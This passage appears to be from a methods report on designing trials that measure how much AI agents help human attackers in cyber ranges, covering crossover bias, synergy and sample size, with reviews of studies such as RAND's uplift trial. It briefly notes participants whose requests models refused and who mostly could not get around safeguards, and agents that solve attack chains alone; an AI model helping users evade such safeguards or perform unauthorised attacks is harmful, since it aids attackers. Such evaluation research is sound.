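In the example, the first analysis would typically estimate synergy at 10, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17. Because this interval excludes zero, the researchers would report synergy, but at twice its real size. The second analysis would typically estimate it at 5, with an interval from about −4 to 14. This interval includes zero, so the result would be inconclusive, but it accurately reflects how much 20 team attempts can establish.

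Using all attempts gives a less accurate estimate here, despite its smaller random error, because of the 5-point bias. Its typical error is √(3.5² + 5²) = 6.1 points, compared with 4.7 for first attempts only. The two methods have the same typical error when π + λ_HT is about 6 points, and below that, using all attempts is more accurate. With 160 operators instead of 40, this threshold falls to about 3, because recruiting more people reduces the random error but not the bias. Liu and Zhang show the same effect for uplift. When carryover is unequal, the confidence interval from a crossover narrows around the wrong value as the trial grows, and the chance that it contains the right value approaches zero.

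Correcting the team average for the gain observed between first and second attempts in the same trial gives the same estimate as discarding the second attempts. The team average is 65, and the observed gain is 70 − 60 = 10. Subtracting half of that gain gives 65 − 5 = 60, which is exactly the mean of the first attempts and has the same random error.

Koner reports the common criticism that analyzing only first periods defeats the purpose of running a crossover. This criticism has less force in a trial with an agent, because the comparison between teams and the agent doesn't pair each person's team and solo scores. For that comparison, second team attempts only increase the sample size. A trial can therefore use only first attempts to estimate the team's margin over the agent, and both attempts to estimate uplift if its designers have good reasons to expect nearly equal carryover.

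Readers can make this choice for themselves only if the study gives the means for each period and sequence, and many studies don't. Li and colleagues examined 83 crossover trials of treatments for glaucoma and high eye pressure. At least 82 used data from more than one period to estimate the effect, but only 16 presented the first period separately. Readers given only an average team score of 65 can't tell whether it comes from 60 and 70 or from 65 and 65, and only the second pair would be free of this bias.

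### Which solo score to subtract

If humans clearly score higher alone than the agent does, synergy equals uplift and its estimate has the same error, (λ_HT − λ_TH)/2, so practice cancels out of it too. With A = 30 in the worked example, true synergy is 20 and the crossover estimate is 14. If the agent clearly scores higher alone, the error is (π + λ_HT)/2.

In between, the crossover can lead the analyst to misrank the operators and the agent. Suppose the agent scores A = 50 and operators working alone average 40 on first attempts. If teams average 60 on first attempts, true synergy is 60 − 50 = 10. But over both periods, the operators' solo average is 51, so they appear better than the agent. The analyst then subtracts 51 from the team average of 65 and reports a synergy of 14. Neither formula alone gives this 4-point error. The comparison between operators and the agent should therefore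 also rely on first attempts.

Even without practice or carryover, estimated synergy is too low on average, because its baseline is the larger of the two measured solo means. Both contain random error, and the larger is more likely to have been raised by chance. The bias is greatest when the two true means are equal, at about 0.4 times the standard error of the difference between the measured means. Suppose the human solo mean has a standard error of 4 points, as with 25 operators, and the agent's has one of 3. The standard error of the difference is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so estimated synergy is 2 points too low on average if the true means are equal. If one true mean is 5 points higher than the other, the bias falls to 0.4 points, and with a gap of 15 points it is negligible.

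More agent runs reduce this error only until most of the remaining noise comes from the operators. Naming the stronger soloist in advance, from pilot runs or an earlier trial, removes the selection, though the choice may turn out to be wrong. Reporting T − H and T − A separately avoids the problem and shows readers which comparison is close. Vaccaro and colleagues used whichever soloist did better on average in each experiment as the baseline, so their negative pooled synergy probably includes a little of this effect. It can't explain much of the result, because it would lower synergy whichever soloist was better, and they found large losses where the AI was better but gains where humans were.

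Practice and selection distort estimated synergy in opposite directions, but there is no reason for the two errors to cancel out. As a trial gets larger, the selection error shrinks towards zero while the practice error stays the same size.

### First-attempt synergy and practised synergy

Someone could object that these carryover effects are not bias, because real attackers also learn a toolset, get used to an agent and apply what they learned on one network to the next. An estimate that excludes this learning would then describe a situation that rarely occurs outside a laboratory.

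The best support for this objection is Greenwald's argument that an experiment should be judged by how closely it resembles the setting to which its results will apply. A between-subject experiment is not automatically the standard for judging a within-subject one, because giving people a single treatment also creates a particular context. Newspaper readers see several opinion columns side by side, so a within-subject experiment on persuasion may be more realistic. Patients with a phobia don't normally receive several kinds of therapy in turn, so a between-subject design is more realistic for them. By the same reasoning, a crossover suits penetration testers who use an agent for some clients and work alone for others. It is much less suitable for attackers who always use an agent.

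The objection is right that practised performance matters, and practice can change synergy from negative to positive. Suppose that, after ten practice attempts in their own condition, operators working with the A = 63 agent score 80 as a team, and operators working alone score 58. Synergy is then 80 − 63 = +17 for practised teams, compared with −3 for beginners with the system. A government worried about experienced criminals would want the figure for practised teams, while one worried about people who download an agent and try it the same evening would want the figure for beginners.

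These are two different quantities, and each needs a name. First-attempt synergy is T − max(H, A), with every operator new to the range and to working with the agent in it. Practised synergy is the same difference after operators have had a stated amount and kind of practice:

practised synergy = T* − max(H*, A)

where T* and H* are the team and solo means after that practice. Without a statement of how much practice and in which condition, the number has no definite meaning.

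The ordinary crossover average measures neither. In the example with A = 63, it gives +2. Half of the team attempts in this average come from people with no practice, and half from people who have made one solo attempt. No operator in the trial makes a team attempt after practising with the agent, as a habitual user would. The average is therefore not an estimate for practised attackers, even if the practice gain is realistic.

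Uplift has the same ambiguity. Jiang and Ding (2025), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, define the effect in period 1 separately from the effect in period 2, and define a separate period 2 effect for each earlier treatment. Suppose second-attempt scores are 50 for operators who work alone twice (HH), 70 for those who work alone and then with the agent (HT), 62 for those who work with the agent and then alone (TH), and 74 for those who work with the agent twice (TT). The agent then adds 70 − 50 = 20 points after a solo attempt and 74 − 62 = 12 points after a team attempt. A trial that uses only HT and TH supplies only the 70 and the 62, and their difference of 8 compares people with different histories, so it estimates neither effect. Estimating both effects requires some operators to repeat a condition, in sequences HH and TT.

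Measuring first-attempt synergy requires only first team attempts, agent runs on the same targets and a few first solo attempts. The measure is still valid after a short introduction to the controls if everyone receives it and the report describes it. The result then applies to people who have had that introduction.

Measuring practised synergy requires more practice before the trial. To study a highly practised skill, Greenwald advises letting people practise until their performance levels off and only then giving them the treatments in counterbalanced order. In a hacking trial, each operator would work through practice targets both alone and with the agent before any attempt counts. By then a further attempt should add little, so π is close to zero and the average of both periods is nearly correct. Carryover could still occur, for example if operators lose motivation when they no longer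 have the agent. With attempts that last eight hours, reaching a plateau might also take weeks, and few trials would have the budget for that.

A trial better represents attackers who always work in one way if each operator practises and competes in a single condition and is scored on several attempts along the way. Greenwald recommends this design for studying how a treatment's effect changes with practice. It would show how many attempts teams need to overtake the agent, and whether solo operators eventually overtake it too. Teams might improve mainly by learning which parts of an attack to leave to the agent. Vaccaro and colleagues found higher synergy in experiments that divided the work between human and AI, but they were comparing different studies, and they caution that their estimates don't establish longer-term effects on learning.

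Researchers testing practised teams also have to decide what the agent may carry over from practice. Even when the agent restarts before every attempt, its users can rewrite its standing instructions, add tools or give it notes from previous attacks. If operators spend ten practice attempts improving those instructions and the agent-alone runs use the original ones, T* − A overstates the human's contribution, because it includes gains that the agent could have kept without a human present. Running the agent alone with each set of instructions would separate those gains from what operators contribute during the attack.

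## How many operators a crossover saves, and how much carryover cancels the saving

Carryover can bias a crossover's estimate of uplift, but that estimate varies less by chance than one from separate groups, so it can still be closer to the truth if the bias is small. How small the bias must be depends on the number of operators, the spread of their scores and how consistently each operator performs.

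### Precision with the same number of people

Suppose that N operators take part and that scores on a single attempt have a standard deviation of σ in both conditions. With separate groups, half the operators work alone and half work with the agent. Each group's mean has a variance (its standard error squared) of σ² divided by N/2, which is 2σ²/N. Estimated uplift is the difference between two independent means, so their variances add:

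variance with separate groups = 4σ²/N

In a crossover, the analyst subtracts each operator's solo score from the same operator's team score. If the two scores were unrelated, the difference would have a variance of 2σ². Subtraction removes whatever the scores have in common, which leaves 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the within-person correlation. Averaging over N operators, half in each sequence, gives

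variance with a crossover = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N

With 40 operators, σ = 25 points and ρ = 0.5, the standard error is 7.9 points for separate groups and 4.0 for the crossover.

Shi and Ye derive the same variances and divide one by the other to compare sample sizes. For equal precision, a crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a between-subject design, which is a quarter at ρ = 0.5 and 40% at ρ = 0.2. Lakens (2016) explains in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs* that the formula divides by two because every participant supplies two scores, so a crossover needs only half as many people even if ρ is zero.

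Researchers sometimes count only this halving. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, compared two versions of a tool that explains warnings about possible security flaws in code. They chose a crossover with 24 participants because separate groups would have needed about twice as many, more than they could recruit. By the formula, separate groups would need 2.7 times as many at ρ = 0.25.

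### People and hours

The saving in working time is smaller, because each person in a crossover works twice. For equal precision, the total number of attempts falls only to 1 − ρ times the number with separate groups. The table shows what a crossover needs to match 160 operators in separate groups, and how precise each design is with 40 operators (σ = 25):

| Design | Operators needed | Attempts needed | Standard error with 40 operators |
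|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 160 | 160 | 7.9 |
| Crossover, ρ = 0 | 80 | 160 | 5.6 |
| Crossover, ρ = 0.2 | 64 | 128 | 5.0 |
| Crossover, ρ = 0.5 | 40 | 80 | 4.0 |
| Crossover, ρ = 0.8 | 16 | 32 | 2.5 |

If an attempt takes eight hours, a crossover at ρ = 0.2 reduces the number of operators by 60% but working time by only 20%, from 1,280 hours to 1,024. That is worthwhile if skilled hackers are hard to find, but hardly so if plenty are available and the main cost is paying them by the day, especially since the crossover also needs a second target.

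Operators who leave between attempts reduce the saving further. Li and colleagues note that missing data usually do more harm in a crossover, because an operator who misses one attempt provides no within-person comparison. If a fifth of the operators don't come back for a second eight-hour day, researchers have to recruit 50 to get 40 complete pairs.

### How consistent operators are

Few estimates of ρ exist for hacking. The trial by Yu and colleagues can't supply one, because each participant worked only once. The closest large body of evidence comes from software engineering. In *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments* (2021), Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues analysed 35 crossovers with 930 participants, who did tasks such as understanding unfamiliar source code with and without design diagrams. The typical correlation was between 0.2 and 0.3.

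That is surprisingly low for a field whose managers expect large and lasting differences in skill, and well below the 0.7 that an earlier paper gave for studies that test people twice. Most of the 35 experiments were the researchers' own, so they may not represent the field. But Liu and Zhang found similar values in within-subject experiments in social science. Across 30 outcomes, their equivalent of ρ had a median of 0.27, and the middle 80% of values ran from 0.04 to 0.54.

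Kitchenham and colleagues suggest several reasons why ρ was low. Many participants were students with the same training, so their skills may have differed little. The tasks may have been too simple for skill to matter, or people may have had too little practice with the methods. The first two reasons are less likely to apply to an eight-hour penetration test, in which the best unassisted person scored about twelve times the median, and such large differences in skill would raise ρ.

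Other features of hacking would lower the correlation. An operator who is good at attacking websites may be poor at taking apart compiled programs, and one lucky early discovery can decide how an attempt goes. The agent may also narrow the gap between strong and weak operators. Madeyski and Kitchenham (2017), in *Effect sizes and their variance for AB/BA crossover design studies*, warn that a technique that helps only the less able participants reduces the correlation.

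Suppose, for example, that differences in skill give solo scores a standard deviation of 20 points but team scores one of only 5, because the agent does most of the hacking. Luck adds a standard deviation of 15 points in both conditions. The correlation between two solo attempts by the same person would then be 0.64, but between a solo attempt and a team attempt it would be only 0.25, even if the best hackers working alone were also the best with the agent. A pilot study that gave people two solo attempts would therefore greatly overstate how many operators a crossover saves.

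It is unclear whether agents narrow the gap this much. Two assisted participants in the trial by Yu and colleagues each used roughly 500 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), but one scored 12 and the other 135. The higher scorer stepped in 83 times and the lower scorer 14 times. The gap in their scores could reflect a lasting difference in skill, which would raise ρ, or one person having a good day and the other a bad one, which would not. Only a second attempt by the same people could show which explanation is right.

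Small pilots won't give a reliable estimate of ρ either. Kitchenham and colleagues simulated experiments with a true correlation of 0.25, and 24% of the samples of ten people gave a negative estimate. They suggest that estimates start to stabilise only with 60 or more participants. Without better evidence, a designer should plan for a ρ of about 0.25 and check that the trial would still be worth running if ρ were zero.

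### The break-even point

Mean squared error combines both kinds of error in one number. It is the variance plus the square of the bias, and its square root is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. Separate groups have no carryover bias, so a crossover with the same number of operators is more accurate if

bias² < 4σ²/N − 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N = 2σ²(1 + ρ)/N

The bias is half the difference between λ_HT and λ_TH, so the crossover pays as long as that difference, in either direction, is smaller than

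2σ√(2(1 + ρ)/N)

With 40 operators, σ = 25 and ρ = 0.5, a crossover has a smaller typical error than separate groups as long as its carryover bias is below √(62.5 − 15.6) = 6.8 points, which means λ_HT and λ_TH differ by less than 13.7 points. In the worked example where operators learned 12 points' worth of techniques from the agent, the bias was 6 points, so the crossover's typical error would be √(4.0² + 6²) = 7.2 points, slightly less than the 7.9 for separate groups.

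The tolerable bias doesn't depend much on ρ. It is 5.6 points at ρ = 0 and 7.5 at ρ = 0.8, so a designer who is unsure about ρ can still use the rule. Uncertainty about carryover matters more. To account for it, a designer can average the squares of the plausible biases and compare the result with the square of the tolerable bias. If the bias is equally likely to be +3 or −9 points, for example, the average square is 45, just under the limit of 46.9.

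This comparison favours the crossover by giving it twice as many attempts. If recruiting is easy, researchers could spend the same hours on 80 people who each work once. The standard error would then be 5.6 points, and the tolerable bias in a 40-person crossover would fall to σ√(2ρ/N), which is 4.0 points at ρ = 0.5 and 2.5 at ρ = 0.2. The 6-point bias in the worked example exceeds both limits, so it would rule out the crossover. The case for a crossover is therefore much stronger when operators are scarce than when only their hours are expensive.

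A different rule applies if the aim is only to show that uplift exists. Shi and Ye calculate that, when carryover shrinks the estimate, a crossover is still more likely than separate groups to detect a benefit if the bias is less than 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2) of the true effect. This limit is 41% at ρ = 0.3 and 50% at ρ = 0.5. With a true uplift of 20 points and ρ = 0.5, carryover could take up to 10 points off the crossover's estimate, and the crossover would still be more likely to detect the uplift. But a trial meant to inform policy usually has to measure how large uplift is, and an estimate of 10 points would be only half the true value. The rule also doesn't cover carryover that exaggerates uplift, which makes false positives more likely.

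### Why larger trials tolerate less carryover

Four times as many operators halve the standard errors of both designs but leave the crossover's bias unchanged, so the tolerable bias halves too. With σ = 25 and ρ = 0.5, in points:

| Operators | Standard error, separate groups | Standard error, crossover | Tolerable bias | Tolerable difference between λ_HT and λ_TH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
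| 40 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| 80 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| 160 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

With the 6-point bias of the worked example, the crossover is more accurate than separate groups only up to 52 operators. At 160, its typical error is 6.3 points, against 4.0 for separate groups. Even the average carryover gap that Liu and Zhang found, 35% of the estimated effect, could be too large for a trial of that size. On an estimated uplift of 20 points, the gap would be 7 points and would bias the estimate by 3.5. The crossover would still be more accurate with 40 operators, but only about as accurate as separate groups with 160.

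A crossover can be the more accurate design and still give misleading confidence intervals. At the break-even point with ρ = 0.5, a 95% confidence interval contains the true uplift only 59% of the time, because its width accounts for random error but not bias. With a 6-point bias, the interval contains the true uplift 67% of the time for 40 operators and 14% for 160. Researchers who accept some carryover to gain precision should widen their intervals to allow for it.

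The trial's results can't show whether its bias exceeds the tolerable bias. Analysts can estimate the bias by comparing the two sequences' total scores, but the standard error of that estimate is σ√(2(1 + ρ)/N), which equals the tolerable bias. With 40 operators, a bias of 6.8 points would be only one standard error from zero. Subtracting the estimated bias doesn't help because, as Madeyski and Kitchenham point out, it brings back the differences between people that the crossover was meant to remove. The corrected estimate is the comparison of first attempts, which has a standard error of 7.9.

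In an early study by Johnson and colleagues, twenty people judged whether security warnings were real, using a new explanation tool for some warnings and an existing product for others. The ten who began with the new tool were right 52% of the time with it and 56% with the existing product. The ten who began with the existing product were right 24% of the time with it and 30% with the new tool. The new tool is 28 points ahead on first attempts alone, but only 1 point ahead when both periods are averaged. The crossover estimate is closer to the truth if the group that began with the new tool was simply better at the task, but the first attempts may be closer if the order of the tools changed how people performed. The four averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

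Even in a larger trial, a small observed gap between periods is only weak evidence that carryover is small. In the HIV-prevention trial that Shi and Ye reanalysed, which had 247 participants, consistent use was 7.6 percentage points higher for the vaginal ring than for the daily pills in the first period and 8.4 points higher in the second. Shi and Ye conclude that carryover was unlikely to have changed the result much. But the 0.8-point gap between the periods has a standard error of at least 9 points if ρ is not negative, so the true gap could have been more than 15 points in either direction. A better reason to expect little bias would have to come from knowing how the participants behaved.

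### Pass-or-fail outcomes and scores that bunch together

The variance formulas also work for success-or-failure outcomes, but the within-person correlation then cannot reach 1 if the two conditions have different success rates. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15% of unassisted people and 65% of assisted people reached the internal network. Imagine a crossover of 40 operators with the same success rates, in which everyone who gets in alone also gets in with the agent. Six people succeed both times, 20 succeed only with the agent, and 14 never succeed. The correlation is 0.31, the highest possible with these success rates.

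The standard error in this best case is 7.9 percentage points, compared with 13.3 for separate groups, so the crossover needs 35% as many people for equal precision. If operators' success when working alone is uncorrelated with their success with the agent, it needs 50%. A designer who chooses this outcome can't count on needing only a quarter as many people, as would be the case with ρ = 0.5. Counting completed stages or measuring the time to reach each one may give a higher correlation.

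Success rates near 0% or 100% cause more trouble. All 40 participants in the same trial got a foothold in the outer network, so that measure shows no uplift, even if the agent made the break-in much quicker. The standard error is zero, even though 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%. A measure limited to the internal machines would give 17 of the 20 unassisted people a zero and couldn't distinguish someone who almost got in from someone who never came close.

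Such limits can also cause ordinary practice to bias the result. Suppose 40% of operators succeed alone on a first attempt and 95% succeed with the agent. Practice might raise the solo rate by 10 points, but it can't raise the team rate by more than 5. If it raises the team rate by 3, the two gains don't cancel out, and the crossover understates uplift by 3.5 points, even though operators gain the same practice from either condition. Before choosing the number of operators, researchers should try the targets in both conditions and replace any on which almost everyone succeeds or almost everyone fails.

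## Using separate groups of operators

A between-subject trial has no carryover, but it relies on the two groups being alike apart from the agent. Random assignment makes them alike on average, but small groups can still differ by chance. The groups can also become less comparable during the trial if operators in the control group, who are supposed to work alone, secretly use AI, or if some operators drop out.

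### Random assignment within skill levels

Suppose eight of 40 operators are experts. If researchers randomly pick 20 operators to receive the agent, one group will get at least six of the experts about 24% of the time. If experts score 40 points more than everyone else, a split of six to two moves estimated uplift by 8 points. Researchers can prevent this by sorting operators into skill levels and randomly giving the agent to half the operators at each level.

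In their trial, Yu and colleagues sorted participants into four levels of experience, judged from résumés and documented projects, and paired them before assigning them to groups. Each group had three people at the highest level, ten at the next, six at the third and one at the lowest. The assisted partner scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. However, if one person in a pair drops out, the partner has no one to be compared with. Blocks of four or six people from the same level balance the groups nearly as well and lose less data when someone leaves.

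The gain in precision depends on how well the levels predict scores. If they explain a fifth of the variance, the standard error in the running example (40 operators, standard deviation 25) falls from 7.9 to 7.1 points, provided the analysis compares people within levels. Years of experience may explain less than that, so a short practical test would probably be a better basis for the levels.

Past use of AI should also be balanced between groups. Yu and colleagues used it as a secondary matching criterion. In their survey of 167 people with penetration-testing experience, 95% had used language models for such work in the previous year, though the true share may be lower because the respondents were volunteers. Even so, many experienced operators in a control group now have to work without a tool they normally use, and they may score lower than people who are used to working without it.

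### Keeping AI out of the control group

A control group needs ordinary reference material, because hackers without AI still look things up. In a study of biology tasks, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, which makes an internet-only condition harder to enforce. The instructions have to specify whether these answers count as AI, and the network should block them if they do.

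Secret use of AI by control operators makes uplift look smaller. If four of 20 control operators use an agent and gain the full 20 points from it, the control average rises from 40 to 44 and estimated uplift falls from 20 points to 16. Yu and colleagues recorded the screen of every attack machine, which can reveal a chatbot in a browser but not one on a phone. Supervising operators in person solves that problem. For remote operators, researchers can look for long, polished scripts pasted all at once, and can ask about AI use afterwards, promising that an honest answer won't affect payment.

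Removing the people who cheated can introduce a new bias, because they may have been the ones who were struggling. The main analysis should keep everyone in the group to which they were assigned. If the researchers know that a fifth of the control group used the agent, they can divide the 16-point estimate by 0.8 to recover the effect of 20 points. This works only if they have identified the users correctly and the agent helped those users about as much as it helped the assisted group.

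Also, some people in the assisted group may barely use the agent. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the heaviest user consumed 35 times as many tokens as the lightest. Excluding light users would have the same problem as excluding cheats. The basic result of a between-subject trial is therefore the effect of access to an agent, whatever people do with it.

Graders have to apply the same standard to both groups, which is difficult when an agent helps to write the reports. Yu and colleagues rejected about 26% of the 411 findings claimed by the assisted group and about 19% of the 139 claimed by the control group. The assisted group made 3.0 times as many claims as the control group but had only 2.7 times as many verified findings, so counting unchecked claims would have modestly exaggerated uplift.

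### People who leave

Operators who learn that they won't get the agent may lose interest and drop out. If the four weakest of 20 control operators, who would have scored 10 points each, leave before they start, the control group's average rises from 40 to 47.5 and the estimated uplift falls from 20 points to 12.5.

Someone who gives up partway through can stay in the analysis with the points earned so far, because real attackers also give up. People who never start have no score, but researchers can calculate how much their absence could affect the result. If all four would have scored zero, the control average would be 38 and uplift would be 22. If all four would have scored 100, the control average would be 58 and uplift would be 2. This range is wide even though only a tenth of the operators are missing, so preventing dropouts is better than correcting for them. To prevent them, researchers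 can announce the conditions as late as possible, pay both groups the same on completion, and let the control group try the agent after the trial.

### Adding a solo baseline attempt

Researchers can also account for differences in skill by measuring them. Every operator first attacks one target alone. The researchers then randomly assign half of the operators to attack a new target alone and the other half to attack it with the agent. Both groups start the second attempt with the same kind of experience, and nobody works alone after working with the agent. If the second attempts average 50 points alone and 70 with the agent, the uplift is 20 points.

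The baseline scores make this comparison more precise. Suppose the operators who get the agent happened to score 6 points higher on the baseline. With a within-person correlation (ρ) of 0.5 and equally spread scores, they would be expected to score 3 points higher on the second attempt even without the agent. If the groups finish 23 points apart, adjusted uplift is therefore 20. A baseline with correlation ρ predicts a share ρ² of the variance in later scores, so the adjustment leaves 1 − ρ² of it:

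variance with a baseline = 4σ²(1 − ρ²)/N

Simply subtracting each person's baseline score is worse, because it treats a lucky first attempt as if it were all skill. The table gives standard errors in points for σ = 25:

| Design | Operators | Attempts | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 40 | 40 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Baseline, subtracted | 40 | 80 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
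| Baseline, adjusted for | 40 | 80 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| Separate groups | 80 | 80 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Crossover | 40 | 80 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

At ρ = 0.25, a full-length baseline hardly improves the estimate. Even at ρ = 0.5, using the same hours to test 40 more people would improve it more, if they are available. A shorter baseline is easier to justify. If it takes a fraction f of the time of the main attempt, it improves the estimate more than using those hours for extra operators when ρ² is greater than f/(1 + f). An eight-hour baseline before an eight-hour attempt needs a correlation above 0.71, while a two-hour baseline needs one above 0.45. However, a short baseline may predict a long attempt less well.

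Besides improving precision, the baseline lets researchers form blocks from measured skill instead of résumés. They can also wait until after the baseline to tell people their condition, so anyone who leaves before then can't bias the comparison between groups. If people leave later, their baseline scores show whether they were weaker than those who stayed.

But the result applies to operators who have already made one solo attempt. If knowing the range adds 8 points to a later solo score and only 3 to a later team score, uplift falls from 20 points on a first attempt to 15 on the second. Fifteen is correct for operators with that experience but too low for operators new to the range. The design also measures first-attempt synergy poorly, because every team score includes the full practice gain and no agent score does.

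### The RAND trial

In a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the AI Security Institute, Aguirre and colleagues tested how much AI helps attackers below expert level. The difference between beginners and people with some experience matters in this trial, whose participants belonged to different skill tiers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI. The tasks formed three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up a complete operation.

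Separate groups work well for testing what untrained people can do. A novice who has spent a day being guided through an attack has had some training, so a later solo attempt would not show how an untrained person performs.

On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. AI's effect on whole-chain completion was mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI.

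These results are compatible with no uplift or with substantial uplift. With 157 people in two equal groups, the standard error of a difference in completion rates can be as high as 8 points. For a tier containing half of the participants, it can reach 11. An uplift of 18 points would then be 1.6 standard errors from zero, and the 13-point gap between the tiers would be less than one standard error from zero. Detecting an 18-point uplift with 80% probability could require about 120 novices in each group. Aguirre and colleagues are therefore right that the evidence for a larger gain among novices is "limited".

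The harder chains were too difficult to show whether the groups differed. The same problem arose in a laboratory trial with 153 novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of those with language models (about four people) completed the full workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (about five).

Scores for individual steps were more informative in the RAND trial. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. A solo baseline could have hidden part of this effect, because the control group might have learned the same basics during it, or both groups might have become discouraged before anyone received AI.

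Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. This comparison includes only people who finished, so the groups compared may differ despite random assignment. If AI let some weaker novices finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed, the figures understate how much it speeds up any one person.

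Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial's estimates therefore describe models with safeguards, used by people who mostly didn't know how to get around them. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, chose a model partly because it rarely interrupted authorised testing. Their participants also had more experience and an agent that could run commands itself. These differences could each help explain why Yu and colleagues found much larger uplift.

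### Agents of 2026 and people of 2025

In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. Sperisen and colleagues found that it solved every challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with unresponsive processes. In the earlier trial, people had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, and almost none completed the harder chains.

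The difference between the two results doesn't show that humans make agents dramatically worse, because the tests differed in other ways. The people had older models for advice and did the work themselves. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would have more than tripled in the eight months between August and April. The retest also let one model exploit access that another had left behind.

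Other comparisons between the two studies are safer. People working without AI probably hacked about as well in April 2026 as they had a few months earlier, so the retest is good evidence that the newer agent beats unaided novices on these challenges. A novice who starts Claude Code and leaves it alone should do about as well as the agent by itself, which supports the conclusion by Sperisen and colleagues that such attacks are now within reach of non-experts. Only a new team condition could show whether novices would leave the agent alone or interfere and worsen its performance.

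Even unaided scores become unreliable over longer periods. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median time from the start of its annual contest to a recorded solution fell from 26.1 hours in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025 and 13.8 in 2026. The challenges and entrants also changed, so these figures don't isolate AI's effect, but an old contest result would still be a poor substitute for a current control group.

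A model's name isn't enough to identify the agent. The AI Security Institute tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of the institute's cyber ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the hardest range shows that the agents in RAND's retest are now out of date. The agent-alone runs should therefore use the same version as the teams and take place in the same weeks. If a better agent appears during the trial, researchers can test it separately, but they would need new teams to estimate its synergy with humans.

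### Comparisons without random assignment

Much of the other evidence compares groups that formed themselves. NeuroGrid was a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking practice and competitions. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, about 73% of the 120 with AI agents completed at least one, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. People supervised the agents, so the contest compared human-agent teams with human-only teams, with no agent-only condition.

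Entrants chose their own condition in the Hack The Box contest, whose results the company describes as "the most operationally realistic dataset available" on this question. Teams that took the trouble to connect an agent may well have been more skilled and committed than the average human-only team; many of the human-only teams probably entered out of curiosity. The 27-point difference combines any such advantages with the effect of AI, and the completion rates alone aren't enough to separate them.

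NeuroGrid's results also don't show clearly which teams benefit most. Help Net Security reports that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Both findings can be true, because strong teams may already solve most of what they attempt and gain mainly in speed. Teams were also ranked by their results in the contest, so an AI team and a human team with similar ranks may not have started with similar skill.

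In the university competition that Tang and colleagues studied, all 41 participants, out of 95 entrants, had access to an AI assistant, so there was no human-alone group. The researchers compared human teams with four agent systems, each tested with three models. The best of the 12 combinations scored 4,900 points, enough for second place. Its developers then worked with it on the five challenges it had failed and solved two of them, which raised the score to 5,700, ahead of every human team.

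That 800-point increase does not measure synergy, because the developers knew their own agent far better than a student knew the chat assistant, and they had extra time. They also returned only to failures, so the score could rise but not fall. If the agent had a 30% chance of solving each of the five on another try, it would have solved 1.5 of them on average without any help. A fair test would have given the agent the same extra time alone. One case does suggest that a person helped. The agent kept trying to run a graphical program on a machine without a display until a person told it to study the code instead.

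The ten professionals and the agents in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* differed in ways besides being human or AI. The strongest agent, ARTEMIS, could run up to eight sub-agents at once, while each professional worked alone. The professional who came first had scouted the network before the official start. The researchers worked with the university's IT staff to fix flaws as participants reported them, so people who started later may have faced a harder target. Two versions of ARTEMIS with different models scored 95.2 and 53.2, which put one in second place and the other in the middle of the ranking. The researchers say the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests.

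Experiments that recruit people in several rounds need similar care. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, 2025) describes three experiments on how cognitive biases affect human attackers on a cyber range, each with its own dataset. Random assignment within one experiment does not make its participants comparable with those in another, because their skill, the instructions or the state of the range may differ. The same would apply to a hacking trial that tested people alone in spring and teams in autumn. Researchers who can't recruit everyone at once should assign some people to each condition in every round, and compare people only within the same round.

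## Preparing targets and agents: matched pairs and clean resets

An operator who attacks the same network twice already knows the way in the second time, so any design with more than one attempt per operator needs more than one target. For *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025) needed each participant in hacking contests to face a challenge both with and without a certain defence, so they built two challenges that looked different but required the same techniques.

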